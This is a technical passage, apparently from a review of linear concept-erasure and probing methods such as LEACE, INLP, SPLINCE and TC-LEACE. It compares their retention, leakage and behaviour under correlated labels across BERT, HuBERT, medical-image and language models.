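The results for phones resemble those for BERT. The probing methods retain the most but leak nearly everything, while LEACE retains a fairly large amount and leaks much less. Its leakage is still 22 points above the baseline, although the phones are the same in all three parts of the data.

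| Speaker subspace from | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 79.9 | 2.7 | 92.2 | 12.2 |
| Logistic regression | 47.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 | 12.4 |
| LDA | 48.8 | 63.6 | 88.3 | 12.4 |
| Centroids | 18.1 | 54.3 | 38.7 | 12.5 |
| Covariance removal | 18.0 | 54.4 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| LEACE | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| Random | 7.5 | 77.4 | 42.3 | 12.4 |

No estimator finds a subspace that contains speaker identity well. With LEACE, a probe identifies the speaker 48.9% of the time from inside the subspace and 54.4% of the time from outside it. The most likely reason is that the directions that distinguish one group of 40 people don't fully capture what distinguishes another group. Using far more speakers and more dimensions helps, but makes the subspace somewhat less pure. Choosing another layer doesn't solve the problem, because the early layers have higher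 retention but also higher leakage.

The tables partly support the earlier claim of separation. Deleting any of the speaker subspaces raises the error on phones by at most 0.3 points. But these deletions leave much of the speaker information in place, which makes them less likely to raise the phone error.

The earlier claim rested on the centroid method, which does less well when judged by purity. A probe recognises phones with 61.3% accuracy from the centroid method's speaker subspace, compared with 57.7% from a random subspace. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) cites the orthogonality findings as a sign that speech models may organise different kinds of information into disentangled subspaces. On HuBERT, the LEACE results, with a purity of 88.3%, fit that suggestion much better than the centroid results do.

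### Checking the predicted pairings

According to the algebra, LEACE should match LDA on retention and purity, and it should match covariance removal on leakage and interference. Holstege and colleagues independently proved a theorem that covers the match with covariance removal. If two projections delete the same subspace, a linear classifier trained without regularisation on the edited vectors makes the same predictions whichever projection was used, because an invertible linear map connects the two sets of vectors. The theorem assumes that the loss has a single best solution.

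The four tables contain 16 such pairs of scores, and the largest difference within a pair is 0.3 points. For speaker identity, for example, LEACE and LDA have the same purity and nearly the same retention (48.9% and 48.8%), while LEACE and covariance removal have the same leakage and interference.

Naowarat and colleagues also repeated the BERT experiment after *fine-tuning* the model (training it further) to predict professions. In this repeat, six of the eight pairs agree to within 0.1 points. The exceptions are gender leakage (68.5% for LEACE and 67.8% for covariance removal) and profession interference (13.8% and 15.0%). Regularisation or incomplete training of the probes could cause differences of this size.

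The close agreement means LEACE's good overall results need no separate explanation, because it gets the better scores of each method. Logistic regression is less predictable. It retains more phone information than LDA (87.0% against 82.5%), but its speaker subspace is less pure (73.8% against 88.3%). So even two probes can find different subspaces for the same concept.

### Several subspaces for one concept

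Naowarat and colleagues conclude that a concept may have several subspaces with high retention. They point out that logistic regression and LEACE find subspaces in BERT that retain gender equally well but leak very different amounts.

The leakage of the probing methods is enough to show that high retention doesn't identify a single gender subspace. After the LDA direction is deleted from BERT's representations, a new probe still predicts gender with 99.0% accuracy. This probe effectively uses a direction perpendicular to the deleted one, because the representations no longer vary along the deleted direction. BERT's representation space therefore contains at least two perpendicular directions from which a probe can predict gender about 99% of the time.

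Naowarat and colleagues describe this as redundancy, but the many good probes may all depend on the same line, the mean difference, and use different activations to cancel noise. Deleting that line alone brings every linear probe down to about 59% accuracy, so the redundancy needn't mean that BERT stores several separate copies of gender.

Fine-tuning makes the choice of subspace even less certain. In the fine-tuned BERT, a probe on the full space predicts profession with 84.1% accuracy, and so does a probe on a random subspace. Deleting the random subspace leaves accuracy at 84.2%. If fine-tuning pushes the professions far apart, they may stay apart under almost any projection that keeps about two dozen dimensions. High retention would then be weak evidence for any particular subspace.

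This matters for claims about how a network arranges its concepts, though some of them need only one suitable subspace. Hernandez and Andreas found that a small nonlinear probe could predict 45 part-of-speech tags almost as well from 10 or fewer dimensions as from all of them, and the existence of other subspaces doesn't undermine that. They also looked for a hierarchy by finding a subspace for all parts of speech and then searching inside it for a smaller one that distinguishes types of noun or verb. Many layers had such nested subspaces, but they found no small one for nouns in three of the BERT layers they tested. That negative result is less secure because they searched only the part-of-speech subspace that training happened to produce, and another equally accurate subspace might have contained one.

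Claims about angles or alignment have the same problem. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) measures how closely the gradients of a language model's training loss align with concept subspaces found by linear probes. In BERT, the probe's direction and the direction whose removal hides gender are clearly different, so a gradient could align with one and not the other. The method accepts any linear subspace, so one could repeat the measurement with LEACE to see whether the conclusion holds.

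### Beyond two models and linear probes

The case for checking several estimators is strong, but the ranking of the five estimators is based on two models and four concepts. Naowarat and colleagues expect their conclusions about estimators to generalise because BERT and HuBERT are very different, but they are more cautious about generalising their conclusions about particular concepts. Their measures compare only two concepts at a time. They used only linear probes, although the framework also allows nonlinear ones, and didn't test whether changing a subspace changes what the network does.

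Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, compared a different set of methods by their effects on four language models. Their concepts included animals, countries and days of the week. For each method, they took random points from the estimated subspace and mixed them into the model's activations while it answered an unrelated prompt:

h′ = (1 − α) h + α s

Here h is the original activation vector, s is the sampled point and α sets the strength of the change. If the subspace represents animals, the answers should mention many different animals. Another language model graded the answers on this, on fluency and on how well they followed the prompt. The final score combines the grades on a scale from 0 to 2.

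On the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, five methods of choosing the subspace scored between 1.54 and 1.59. They included a linear probe, differences between class means, and two methods that use no class labels. For days of the week, the same five methods scored within 0.08 of one another on each of the four models. Subspaces chosen by quite different methods can therefore work about equally well for steering a model, which fits the idea that a concept has no single correct subspace.

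The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five methods centre their subspace on the average activation for the concept. On Gemma-3-1B, a baseline that scattered points in every direction around that average, without a subspace, scored 1.39. It did much worse on the other three models, so the choice of directions matters there. Appapogu and colleagues didn't include LEACE, and their test adds a concept to a model's activations instead of deleting one.

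## What happens when concepts are correlated

A probe restricted to the profession subspace that LEACE found in BERT predicted gender with 73.4% accuracy. This could be because BERT represents gender and profession along overlapping directions, or because the two are correlated in the biographies. Naowarat and colleagues warn that methods cannot achieve good disentanglement scores if the concepts themselves are entangled. Correlation also changes which directions probing and erasure find, even when each concept has its own activation.

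### Two labels that agree 80% of the time

Suppose z is a concept to erase and y is a task to keep. Each label is +1 or −1 equally often, and the two agree in 80% of examples. Each has its own activation:

x₁ = z + noise
x₂ = y + noise

The noise is independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Changing z with y fixed moves only x₁, so the true direction for z is (1, 0).

Neither probing nor erasure finds that direction. When z is +1, y averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and when z is −1, y averages −0.6. The mean difference for z, which erasure uses, is therefore (2, 1.2), 31 degrees away from (1, 0). The best probe divides each component by the variance within the z classes (0.25 and 0.89), which gives a reading direction of (1, 0.17), about 10 degrees away.

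Linear erasure of z has to delete (2, 1.2). All that remains is the coordinate at right angles to it, t = x₂ − 0.6x₁, whose average is y − 0.6z:

| z | y | Share of examples | Average of t | Accuracy on y after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 40% | 0.4 | 75.4% |
| −1 | −1 | 40% | −0.4 | 75.4% |
| −1 | +1 | 10% | 1.6 | 99.7% |
| +1 | −1 | 10% | −1.6 | 99.7% |

Both z classes now have a mean of 0, so the data linearly guard z. But the accuracy of the best linear predictor of y drops from 98.1% to 80.2%, and the entire drop comes from examples where the labels agree.

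The erasure lowers task accuracy by 18 points, and anyone who knows y can still predict z fairly well. Among examples with y = +1, t averages 0.4 when z is +1 and 1.6 when z is −1. A cut-off at 1 recovers z with 84.8% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two values of z), compared with 97.7% before the erasure.

### Probes use features they don't need

The probe gives some weight to x₂ because x₂ helps it predict z. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use another concept's features even when they don't improve its accuracy. They assume ideal conditions, in which the concept and the task have separate activations and the concept's own activations predict it perfectly.

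Their proof concerns probes that maximise the *margin*, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic regression without regularisation approaches the same solution on perfectly separable data if training continues long enough. Take four invented biographies, with gender in the first activation and profession in the second:

| Biography | Original | After one round of INLP | After deleting the mean difference |
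|---|---|---|---|
| Woman surgeon | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Woman nurse | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, −1) |
| Man surgeon | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Man nurse | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |

The sign of the first activation gives gender perfectly, and a probe that reads only this activation has a margin of 1. A probe that reads along (1, 1) is just as accurate, but its margin is √2 (about 1.41), with all four points at that distance from its boundary. Training therefore moves the probe toward (1, 1), which gives profession as much weight as gender. Gender and profession are uncorrelated across the four biographies, but the two points nearest the first probe's boundary are a woman surgeon and a man nurse, and it is enough that profession predicts gender for those two.

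The general proof works the same way. If the task's features predict the concept at the points nearest the clean boundary, tilting the boundary slightly towards those features moves it away from these points. A small enough tilt still leaves the other points farther from the boundary than these, so some tilted probe always has a larger margin than the clean one.

INLP then deletes the tilted direction. In the table, one round maps the woman surgeon and the man nurse to the same point, so no classifier can distinguish their professions. The second activation, which contained no information about gender before, now averages −1 for women and 1 for men. Kumar and colleagues call this "mixing" and prove that later rounds can't undo it. Each further round shrinks the vectors, and enough rounds can reduce them to zero.

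### INLP on classifiers that ignore the concept

To test whether this happens outside the proof's assumptions, Kumar and colleagues trained each task classifier only on examples with a single value of the concept, so the concept could not help predict the task label. They then froze the classifiers and ran INLP on the activations. A perfect removal method would have left the classifiers' accuracy unchanged.

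The experiments used four tasks. In MultiNLI, a data set of sentence pairs, the task was to detect contradictions, and the concept was the presence of words like "nobody" and "never". Two tasks used tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept. The fourth used synthetic data. Its task was to detect number words, and its concept was sentence length. The experiments varied how often the task and concept labels agreed in each task.

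On MultiNLI, INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance at every agreement rate except 50%, where the labels are uncorrelated. On the two Twitter tasks, accuracy fell below 60% when the labels were correlated. On the synthetic task, accuracy fell to 50% at every agreement rate, and it fell faster when the labels agreed more often.

Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In the synthetic task with 80% agreement, task accuracy began to drop at iteration 27. By then, changing the concept in the input shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP, so the procedure had increased the dependence it was meant to remove.

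Adversarial training teaches a network to do its task while making a probe for the concept fail. On MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at roughly the rate at which the concept and task labels agree. A probe could reach that accuracy using task features alone, so the result doesn't show whether the concept's own features are gone.

These results are strong evidence against running INLP on correlated data in front of a frozen classifier. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method based on probes will fail similarly. LEACE and covariance removal don't train a probe, so the margin argument doesn't apply to them. In the four biographies, the class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so both methods delete the direction (1, 0), which removes gender and leaves profession intact.

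Changing the eraser doesn't remove the effect of correlated labels, though, as the 18-point loss in the first example shows. Balancing the data helps more. If the labels agree in a fraction a of the examples, the mean difference for z is (2, 4a − 2), which is (2, 0) when a is one half. An eraser fitted to a balanced sample therefore deletes only x₁, and a new classifier still predicts y with 97.7% accuracy. On the original, unbalanced population, however, this eraser leaves z predictable with 78.6% accuracy, because a probe can use x₂ to predict y, and y agrees with z 80% of the time.

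### Global and task-conditional guardedness

Whether that 78.6% is acceptable depends on the purpose of the erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) considers a hospital that shares activation vectors of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The hospital doesn't want the vectors to reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, because that discloses past treatment. But chest tubes are a treatment for pneumothorax, so the diagnosis alone makes it much easier to guess whether a patient has one. The paper calls inference from the diagnosis *imputation*. It calls whatever else the vectors reveal about chest tubes, among patients with the same diagnosis, *conditional leakage*.

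Concept erasure then has two possible targets. Ordinary, or *global*, linear guardedness requires the mean vector to be the same for every value of z. *Task-conditional* linear guardedness requires the mean to be the same for every value of z within each class of y. He and colleagues prove that no edit can achieve both if y and z are correlated and the edited vectors still contain a linear signal for the task.

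The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose an edit achieves task-conditional guardedness. The mean vector then depends only on y, so call it m₊ for y = +1 and m₋ for y = −1. Let β be the fraction of examples with y = +1 when z is +1, minus the same fraction when z is −1. Averaging over y gives

E[x | z = +1] − E[x | z = −1] = β (m₊ − m₋)

Global guardedness requires the left side to be zero. If β isn't zero, m₊ must equal m₋, so no linear predictor of y can beat a constant guess. The argument uses only averages and holds for every eraser, so a better algorithm can't avoid this result.

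He and colleagues chose the task-conditional target and adapted LEACE to it. *Task-conditional LEACE* (TC-LEACE) computes the covariance between the activations and z separately within each class of y, then deletes both of the resulting directions with the smallest possible edit. It needs both labels for fitting but neither for editing new vectors. In the example with 80% agreement, both directions are (1, 0), so TC-LEACE gives the same result as balancing the data:

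| Accuracy of a new linear probe | Before | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| On y | 98.1% | 80.2% | 97.7% |
| On z, within a class of y (balanced) | 97.7% | 84.8% | 50.0% |
| On z, overall | 98.1% | 50.0% | 78.6% |

(The 50.0% for LEACE in the last row is for a probe trained by logistic regression. A cut-off at t = 0, chosen by hand, would get 60%.)

### Chest X-rays and faces

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Of the 1,423 images that show a chest tube, 1,253 also show a pneumothorax, and β is about 0.77. The table gives AUROC scores for vectors from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. In the last two rows, the probe also receives the diagnosis.

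| Prediction | Before | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Chest tube within a diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Chest tube within a diagnosis, better of linear and nonlinear | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowers the pneumothorax probe's score by 0.176, and TC-LEACE reduces this loss by 76%. As in the worked example, LEACE does most of its damage on cases where the labels agree. Before erasure, the probe could distinguish a pneumothorax with a tube from a normal image more easily than it could a pneumothorax without a tube. After LEACE, a pneumothorax with a tube was much harder to detect than one without.

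The privacy results are weaker. In theory, a linear probe within a diagnosis should score 0.5 after TC-LEACE, but it scores 0.624 on new patients, slightly more than after LEACE. He and colleagues suggest that this is due to sampling error, because only about 100 of the images used for fitting show a tube without a pneumothorax, and the vectors have 768 dimensions. When they fitted the erasers to the released vectors, the probe scored 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnoses after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. In this experiment, then, the conflict the theorem describes is real but accounts for only a small part of the leakage, and the main benefit of TC-LEACE is that it preserves the task.

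He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes and four image models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labelled with attributes such as smiling. After LEACE, the better of a linear and a nonlinear probe could still predict the erased attribute within a task class, with average AUROCs between 0.860 and 0.900. LEACE reduced task performance only slightly, because most of the pairs were weakly correlated. Part of this drop comes from comparing faces with different values of the erased attribute. TC-LEACE lowered that part from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after He and colleagues corrected for testing several hypotheses. In the third of pairs with the strongest correlations, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of that part of the drop. In the third with the weakest, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can delete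 two directions instead of one. The evidence for TC-LEACE is therefore good only when the concept and the task are strongly correlated, and most of it comes from one pair of medical labels.

### Preserving covariance with the task

SPLINCE, which Holstege and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the global target and tries to protect the task in another way. Its matrix P has to satisfy two constraints:

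P Σ_XZ = 0
P Σ_XY = Σ_XY

SPLINCE erases a concept z using a matrix that meets two constraints. The matrix must satisfy LEACE's condition for hiding z, and it must leave the covariance between every activation and the task label y unchanged. Among the matrices that meet both constraints, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the activation vectors least. No such matrix exists if the task's covariance lies entirely within the directions that erasure must delete.

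In the example, the covariances with z and y are (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). SPLINCE moves every point onto the line through (0.6, 1), while LEACE moves it onto the line through (−0.17, 1). Both edits leave only the information in t, so a new unregularised probe predicts y with 80.2% accuracy after either one. Holstege and colleagues proved this equivalence for all projections that delete the same subspace.

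The choice between LEACE and SPLINCE can matter when the classifier is frozen or regularised. With the original classifier for y in the example, LEACE roughly halves the difference between the two classes' average scores, while SPLINCE preserves it. Preserving the difference doesn't improve accuracy here, because SPLINCE enlarges the noise in the scores along with the signal.

Holstege and colleagues tested regularised classifiers on the biographies, using gender as the concept and whether the person was a professor as the task. They varied the correlation between the two in the training data and tested on data where they were uncorrelated. As the training correlation grew, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE and covariance removal, both overall and on the worst-performing combination of gender and profession. They found the same pattern when the concept was a text's language and the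 task was classifying toxic comments.

They also edited the last layer of frozen language models. Each prompt mentioned a profession with a stereotype score (high for "plumber") and a factual gender score (low for "waitress"). The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in either score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she", where 1 means no effect.

| Model | Edit | Stereotype | Factual gender |
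|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both edits nearly eliminate the stereotype effect, and SPLINCE keeps more of the factual effect. But the factual effect still rises by about half in one model and falls by about 30% in the other, so preserving a covariance evidently doesn't guarantee that behaviour is preserved. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, and that prioritising the covariance can distort the vectors.

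SPLINCE is also subject to the conflict between global and conditional guardedness. It achieves global guardedness and preserves a linear task signal, so it must leave some conditional leakage. On the chest X-rays, its results for retrained linear probes were within 0.009 of LEACE's.

### Probes that never saw the concept

Correlated features also make probe accuracy hard to interpret. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured this problem in ResNet50 by training probes on images that didn't contain the concept. For each of 148 visual concepts, such as "car", they started with an ordinary probe, trained on images with and without the concept. They ran this probe on more images without the concept and collected 50 false positives. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from ordinary images without the concept.

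The second probe could detect cars even though none of its training images contained one. On test sets where half the images contained the concept, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary ones. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms. Images generated to activate the ordinary car probe contained roads and vegetation, which faded when the researchers removed the second probe's direction from the ordinary probe's.

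The accuracy figures show that a probe can score well without learning its concept. The similarity is weaker evidence of how much an ordinary probe relies on the background, because the researchers chose the false positives for their high scores on the first probe. Choosing them this way pushes the second probe towards the same direction. Some false positives may also share real features with the concept, as a lorry does with a car.

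Mean-difference directions also pick up correlated concepts. If most photographs of cars also show roads, the average image with a car contains more road than the average image without one. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that mean-difference directions closely resembled those of ordinary probes and usually produced indistinguishable visualisations. Training a probe to mark the object's location in the image helped more, giving a car direction that responded less to roads and more to shiny metal.

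### Varying the correlation on purpose

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) controlled the correlations between concepts by generating 382,459 training sentences from a grammar. Each sentence had labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). By repeating some sentences, they could set the correlation between two labels, such as positive sentiment and science, anywhere from near zero to complete. They trained probes on activations from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and measured how closely each probe's score followed the true label on 1,007 test sentences.

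The probes' scores held steady until the correlation reached about 0.5, then got worse. At correlations of up to 0.9, the probes still did better than *sparse autoencoders*, which are networks that learn, without labels, to rewrite each activation vector as a longer list of numbers, or features, most of which are zero. This suggests that moderate correlation harms probing less than the ResNet50 experiment implies, at least with plenty of data and simple concepts. Two labels that agree 80% of the time, like z and y in the first example, have a correlation of 0.6, just past the point where the probes' scores began to get worse.

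Mueller and colleagues also tested whether they could change one concept without changing the others. They steered the model with the autoencoders' features, not with the probes. For each label, they set the feature that followed it most closely to five times its maximum value, then measured the effects with probes on the model's last layer. They defined *selectivity* as the change in the target label divided by the total change in labels of other concepts. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84, so on average steering changed the other labels more in total than it changed the target.

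Correlation in the autoencoders' training data doesn't seem to explain this. When the correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.9, average selectivity went up in four of six comparisons. Steering two features at once had an effect almost exactly equal to the sum of their separate effects, so the features didn't interfere with one another either. Each feature seems to have influenced several concepts by itself. This suggests that the cause lies in the models, although the probes on the last layer could also have picked up correlated features.

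### Whether an overlap belongs to the model or the dataset

One way to tell whether an overlap comes from the dataset or the representation is to keep the model fixed and change the correlation in the data used to fit and test the subspace. In the example with 80% agreement, the mean difference for z has a component of 4a − 2 along y, which comes from the dataset because it disappears when the labels agree half the time (a = 0.5). An overlap that remains in balanced data comes from the representation. For example, the earlier table of biographies had one woman and one man in each profession, so its labels were uncorrelated, but the directions for gender and profession were still 45 degrees apart.

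For BERT, this would mean refitting the profession subspace on biographies with equal numbers of women and men in every profession, then testing it on a similarly balanced sample. If a probe's accuracy on gender fell from 73.4% to about 50%, the overlap would have come from the gender imbalance in the original biographies. If it stayed near 73%, that would mean BERT itself represents the two concepts along overlapping directions.

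Balancing only works for concepts that somebody has labelled. For example, women and men surgeons might also differ in unlabelled ways, such as specialty or seniority, and the difference between their average activations would include these. Pairs of texts that differ only in the concept avoid this problem. If a biography is rewritten with only the gender changed, the difference between the two activation vectors reflects that change alone. Kumar and colleagues recommend training classifiers to give both versions the same representation, but caution that the result depends on how varied the pairs are and whether they cover every aspect of the concept. Guerner and colleagues use counterfactuals in their definition of containment for a similar purpose.

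An overlap that survives both tests is a property of the model, but it may still come from the pretraining data. BERT learned from text in which gender and profession were correlated, which may be why it places "nurse" near "she". Researchers would have to retrain the model on text without that correlation to find out.

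## How many dimensions a concept takes up, and whether the subspace holds for new data

A large subspace is more likely than a line to contain information about some other concept, so overlap between subspaces depends partly on their size. But the methods give very different sizes for the same concept. To hide gender in BERT, LEACE deletes one dimension, while INLP ran for 300 rounds on the biographies and could have deleted as many as 300. For profession, LEACE deletes at most 27 dimensions, one fewer than the number of labels, yet Hernandez and Andreas could read some concepts from far fewer dimensions than those concepts had labels.

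### Why INLP deletes so many dimensions

INLP's count of hundreds of dimensions for gender in BERT may overstate how many gender takes up. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* explains why, using the case where INLP trains a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. Only the points near the gap determine that classifier's direction. Deleting the direction guarantees that no linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, but most of the points may still be easy to separate, so INLP needs more rounds. On GloVe word vectors, INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds before linear classifiers failed, while deleting the difference between the class means took one.

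If INLP uses LDA classifiers and knows the exact means and covariances, one can work out the number of rounds. Let d be the difference between the class means and S the covariance within classes, as before, and let K be the span of the directions deleted so far. The next classifier's weights w are perpendicular to K, and they are the best weights of that kind if Sw differs from d only by some vector k in K:

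S w = d + k, so w = S⁻¹d + S⁻¹k

The first round of INLP deletes the direction S⁻¹d. The second direction is therefore a combination of S⁻¹d and S⁻²d, the third adds S⁻³d, and so on. INLP finishes when the span of these vectors contains d.

That takes exactly m rounds, where m is the number of distinct variances among the principal axes of S along which d has a component. A linear combination of the deleted vectors multiplies d's component along an axis of variance v by a polynomial in 1/v with no constant term. The combination equals d only if this polynomial equals 1 at all m variances, which requires degree m.

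Suppose three uncorrelated activations have variances 1, 4 and 9 within each class, the two classes are Gaussian and equally common, and the mean difference is (2, 2, 2):

| Rounds of INLP | Length of the remaining mean difference | Accuracy of a new probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.46 | 87.8% |
| 1 | 2.26 | 68.2% |
| 2 | 0.87 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 0 | 50.0% |

Deleting (1, 1, 1) would have hidden the concept in one step and left two dimensions for everything else, but INLP deletes all three. If the three variances had been equal, INLP would also have needed only one round, even with the same class means. The number of rounds therefore depends on how activations vary within classes, which makes it a poor measure of the concept's size. Sampling error doesn't explain the extra rounds, because the calculation assumes exact statistics. BERT's 768 dimensions probably have many different variances, and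 INLP can continue as long as a classifier can detect the remaining difference between classes.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues also found evidence that the extra dimensions INLP removes have little to do with gender. When they added projections along random directions to their single projection, they matched INLP's better scores on word similarity and stereotyped associations.

They also proved that deleting a single direction doesn't always prevent accurate linear classification. For some sets of n points in D dimensions, the best linear classifier still makes at most on the order of n/D mistakes, whichever direction one deletes. This doesn't contradict LEACE's theorem, which concerns convex losses and not accuracy.

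### The smallest subspace to read and the smallest to delete

*LEACE* shows that hiding three classes from linear predictors requires removing at most two directions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tried this on feminine, masculine and neutral words, with 7,500 of each. Two projections reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 34.1%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

A probe may need fewer dimensions than erasure does. The earlier example of three labels along one direction works for any number of labels if their examples cluster tightly at positions 1, 2, 3 and so on. The probe gives label j the score jt − j²/2, where t is an example's position, and this score is highest for the label whose cluster is nearest. So a probe could in principle distinguish 28 professions using one direction.

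If the class means lay exactly on that line, erasure would delete only one dimension too. But suppose three labels have means at (−1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (1, 0), with their examples packed closely around them. A probe can get every label right from the first coordinate. Erasure has to delete both coordinates, because the middle mean is 0.1 off the line and linear guardedness requires the means to be exactly equal. In a finite sample, random variation will usually move the means off any smaller subspace, so an estimate of a concept's dimension needs a rule for ignoring small differences.

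### Ranks in a study of arithmetic

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, used such a rule to measure concept subspaces in three language models (GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B). The models solved addition and multiplication problems with operands from 0 to 99, such as 23 × 17. The researchers recorded each model's activations at the equals sign in five layers, using only problems it answered correctly. They defined 108 concepts, including the operands, their digits, the carries and the digits of the answer. That gives 3 × 5 × 108 = 1,620 combinations of model, layer and concept, which they call *cells*.

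They computed what they call "probe subspaces" without training a classifier. For each cell, they averaged the activations for every value of the concept, subtracted the overall mean and applied a singular value decomposition. They then shuffled the concept's values among the problems 1,000 times and kept only the directions whose singular values were larger than those from 99% of the shuffles. Without this cut-off, the subspace would be the one that covariance removal deletes. The number of directions they kept is therefore closer to the number that erasure removes than to the smallest number a probe needs.

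At least one direction survived in 1,445 cells, or 89%. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues call these cells decodable, by which they mean that the averages differ by more than chance, not that a classifier reached a particular accuracy on new problems. The subspaces had a median of 9 dimensions, a mean of 18.3 and a maximum of 199, out of 4,096 in each model.

These numbers partly reflect the researchers' choice of labels. A digit has ten values, so the average activations for those values can differ along at most nine dimensions, and a concept with a 199-dimensional subspace must have at least 200 values. Labeling the sum of two numbers only as "large" or "small" would give a subspace of at most one dimension from the same activations.

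The subspaces also overlapped. Depending on the model and task, 78% to 91% of concept pairs had subspaces more closely aligned than random subspaces of the same sizes. The concepts are related by arithmetic. In 23 × 17, the product of the units digits is 21, which determines both the last digit of the answer, 1, and the carry, 2. A subspace for the carry will therefore tend to contain information about that product. Lack of room is unlikely to explain the overlap, because even 57 concepts (the number for multiplication) with 18 dimensions each would take up only about a quarter of the space.

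A concept's effect on the answer may also depend on fewer directions than the averages span. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues fitted curves, such as a helix of varying radius, to the points inside the subspaces, with each curve occupying at most five dimensions. Replacing the activation's component in the whole subspace with its average lowered accuracy by an average of 12.6 points over 1,330 cells (some of them repeats with rescaled or otherwise altered activations). Replacing only the component in the curve's dimensions lowered accuracy by 7.7 points, or 61% as much. That share ranged from 32% for addition in Llama to 70% for addition in GPT-J, so five dimensions approximate the whole subspace better in some models than in others.

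### New examples with the same labels

A subspace of the right size can still point in slightly the wrong direction, which is why LEACE's guarantee doesn't extend to new data. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, one can estimate how much this matters. Suppose a probe on the original 768 activations is right 97.7% of the time. An eraser deletes the mean difference estimated from n examples per class, and a new probe then trains on plenty of fresh data:

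| Examples per class used to fit the eraser | Approximate accuracy of the new probe |
|---|---|
| 100 | 91.9% |
| 1,000 | 72.3% |
| 10,000 | 57.7% |
| 100,000 | 52.5% |

The squared error in the estimated difference, measured in units of the spread within classes, is about 2 × 768/n, and the result doesn't otherwise depend on the covariance. With 100 examples per class, the erasure barely works on new data, even though it is perfect on the data used to fit it. This supports He and colleagues' view that sampling error caused the leakage in their chest X-rays.

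More data from the same source solves this problem, but a change in the source is harder to handle. For example, information about phones leaked from HuBERT on recordings of different people. Naowarat and colleagues report that fine-tuning BERT to predict professions also made LEACE leak more, although the labels and biographies stayed the same. Profession leakage rose from 30.0% to 38.0%, and gender leakage rose from 58.6% to 68.5%. They suggest that fine-tuning may have made the representation more redundant.

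### New labels: the speaker experiment

Gender and phone have fixed sets of labels, so the data used to fit an eraser can include examples of every class. New speakers can always appear, so a subspace for speaker identity has to be estimated from a sample of the labels as well as a sample of the examples. More recordings of the same people don't make up for missing speakers. For example, suppose speakers' average vectors vary equally in 200 directions. The averages for 40 people span at most 39 dimensions around their mean, so on average those dimensions capture only about a fifth of the variance among new speakers.

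To test whether this explained LEACE's poor results on speakers in HuBERT, Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspace from the same recordings that trained the probes, so both used the same 40 people. Leakage fell from 54.4% to the baseline of 2.7%, and the other three measures were close to their best values. LEACE can therefore isolate the identities of 40 known people, and its earlier results were poor because the subspace did not generalize to new speakers.

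They next estimated the subspace from 1,172 speakers and varied its number of dimensions. The probes' task was still to identify 40 other speakers. Purity and interference are error rates on phones, and all scores are percentages.

| Speakers used to fit | Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| 1,172 | 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
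| 1,172 | 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 1,172 | 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 1,172 | 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 1,172 | 400 | 76.7 | 8.7 | 44.9 | 15.2 |
| 1,172 | 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 1,172 | 600 | 78.3 | 5.3 | 19.0 | 21.3 |
| 1,172 | 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |
| Best case | | 80.0 | 2.7 | 92.1 | 12.2 |

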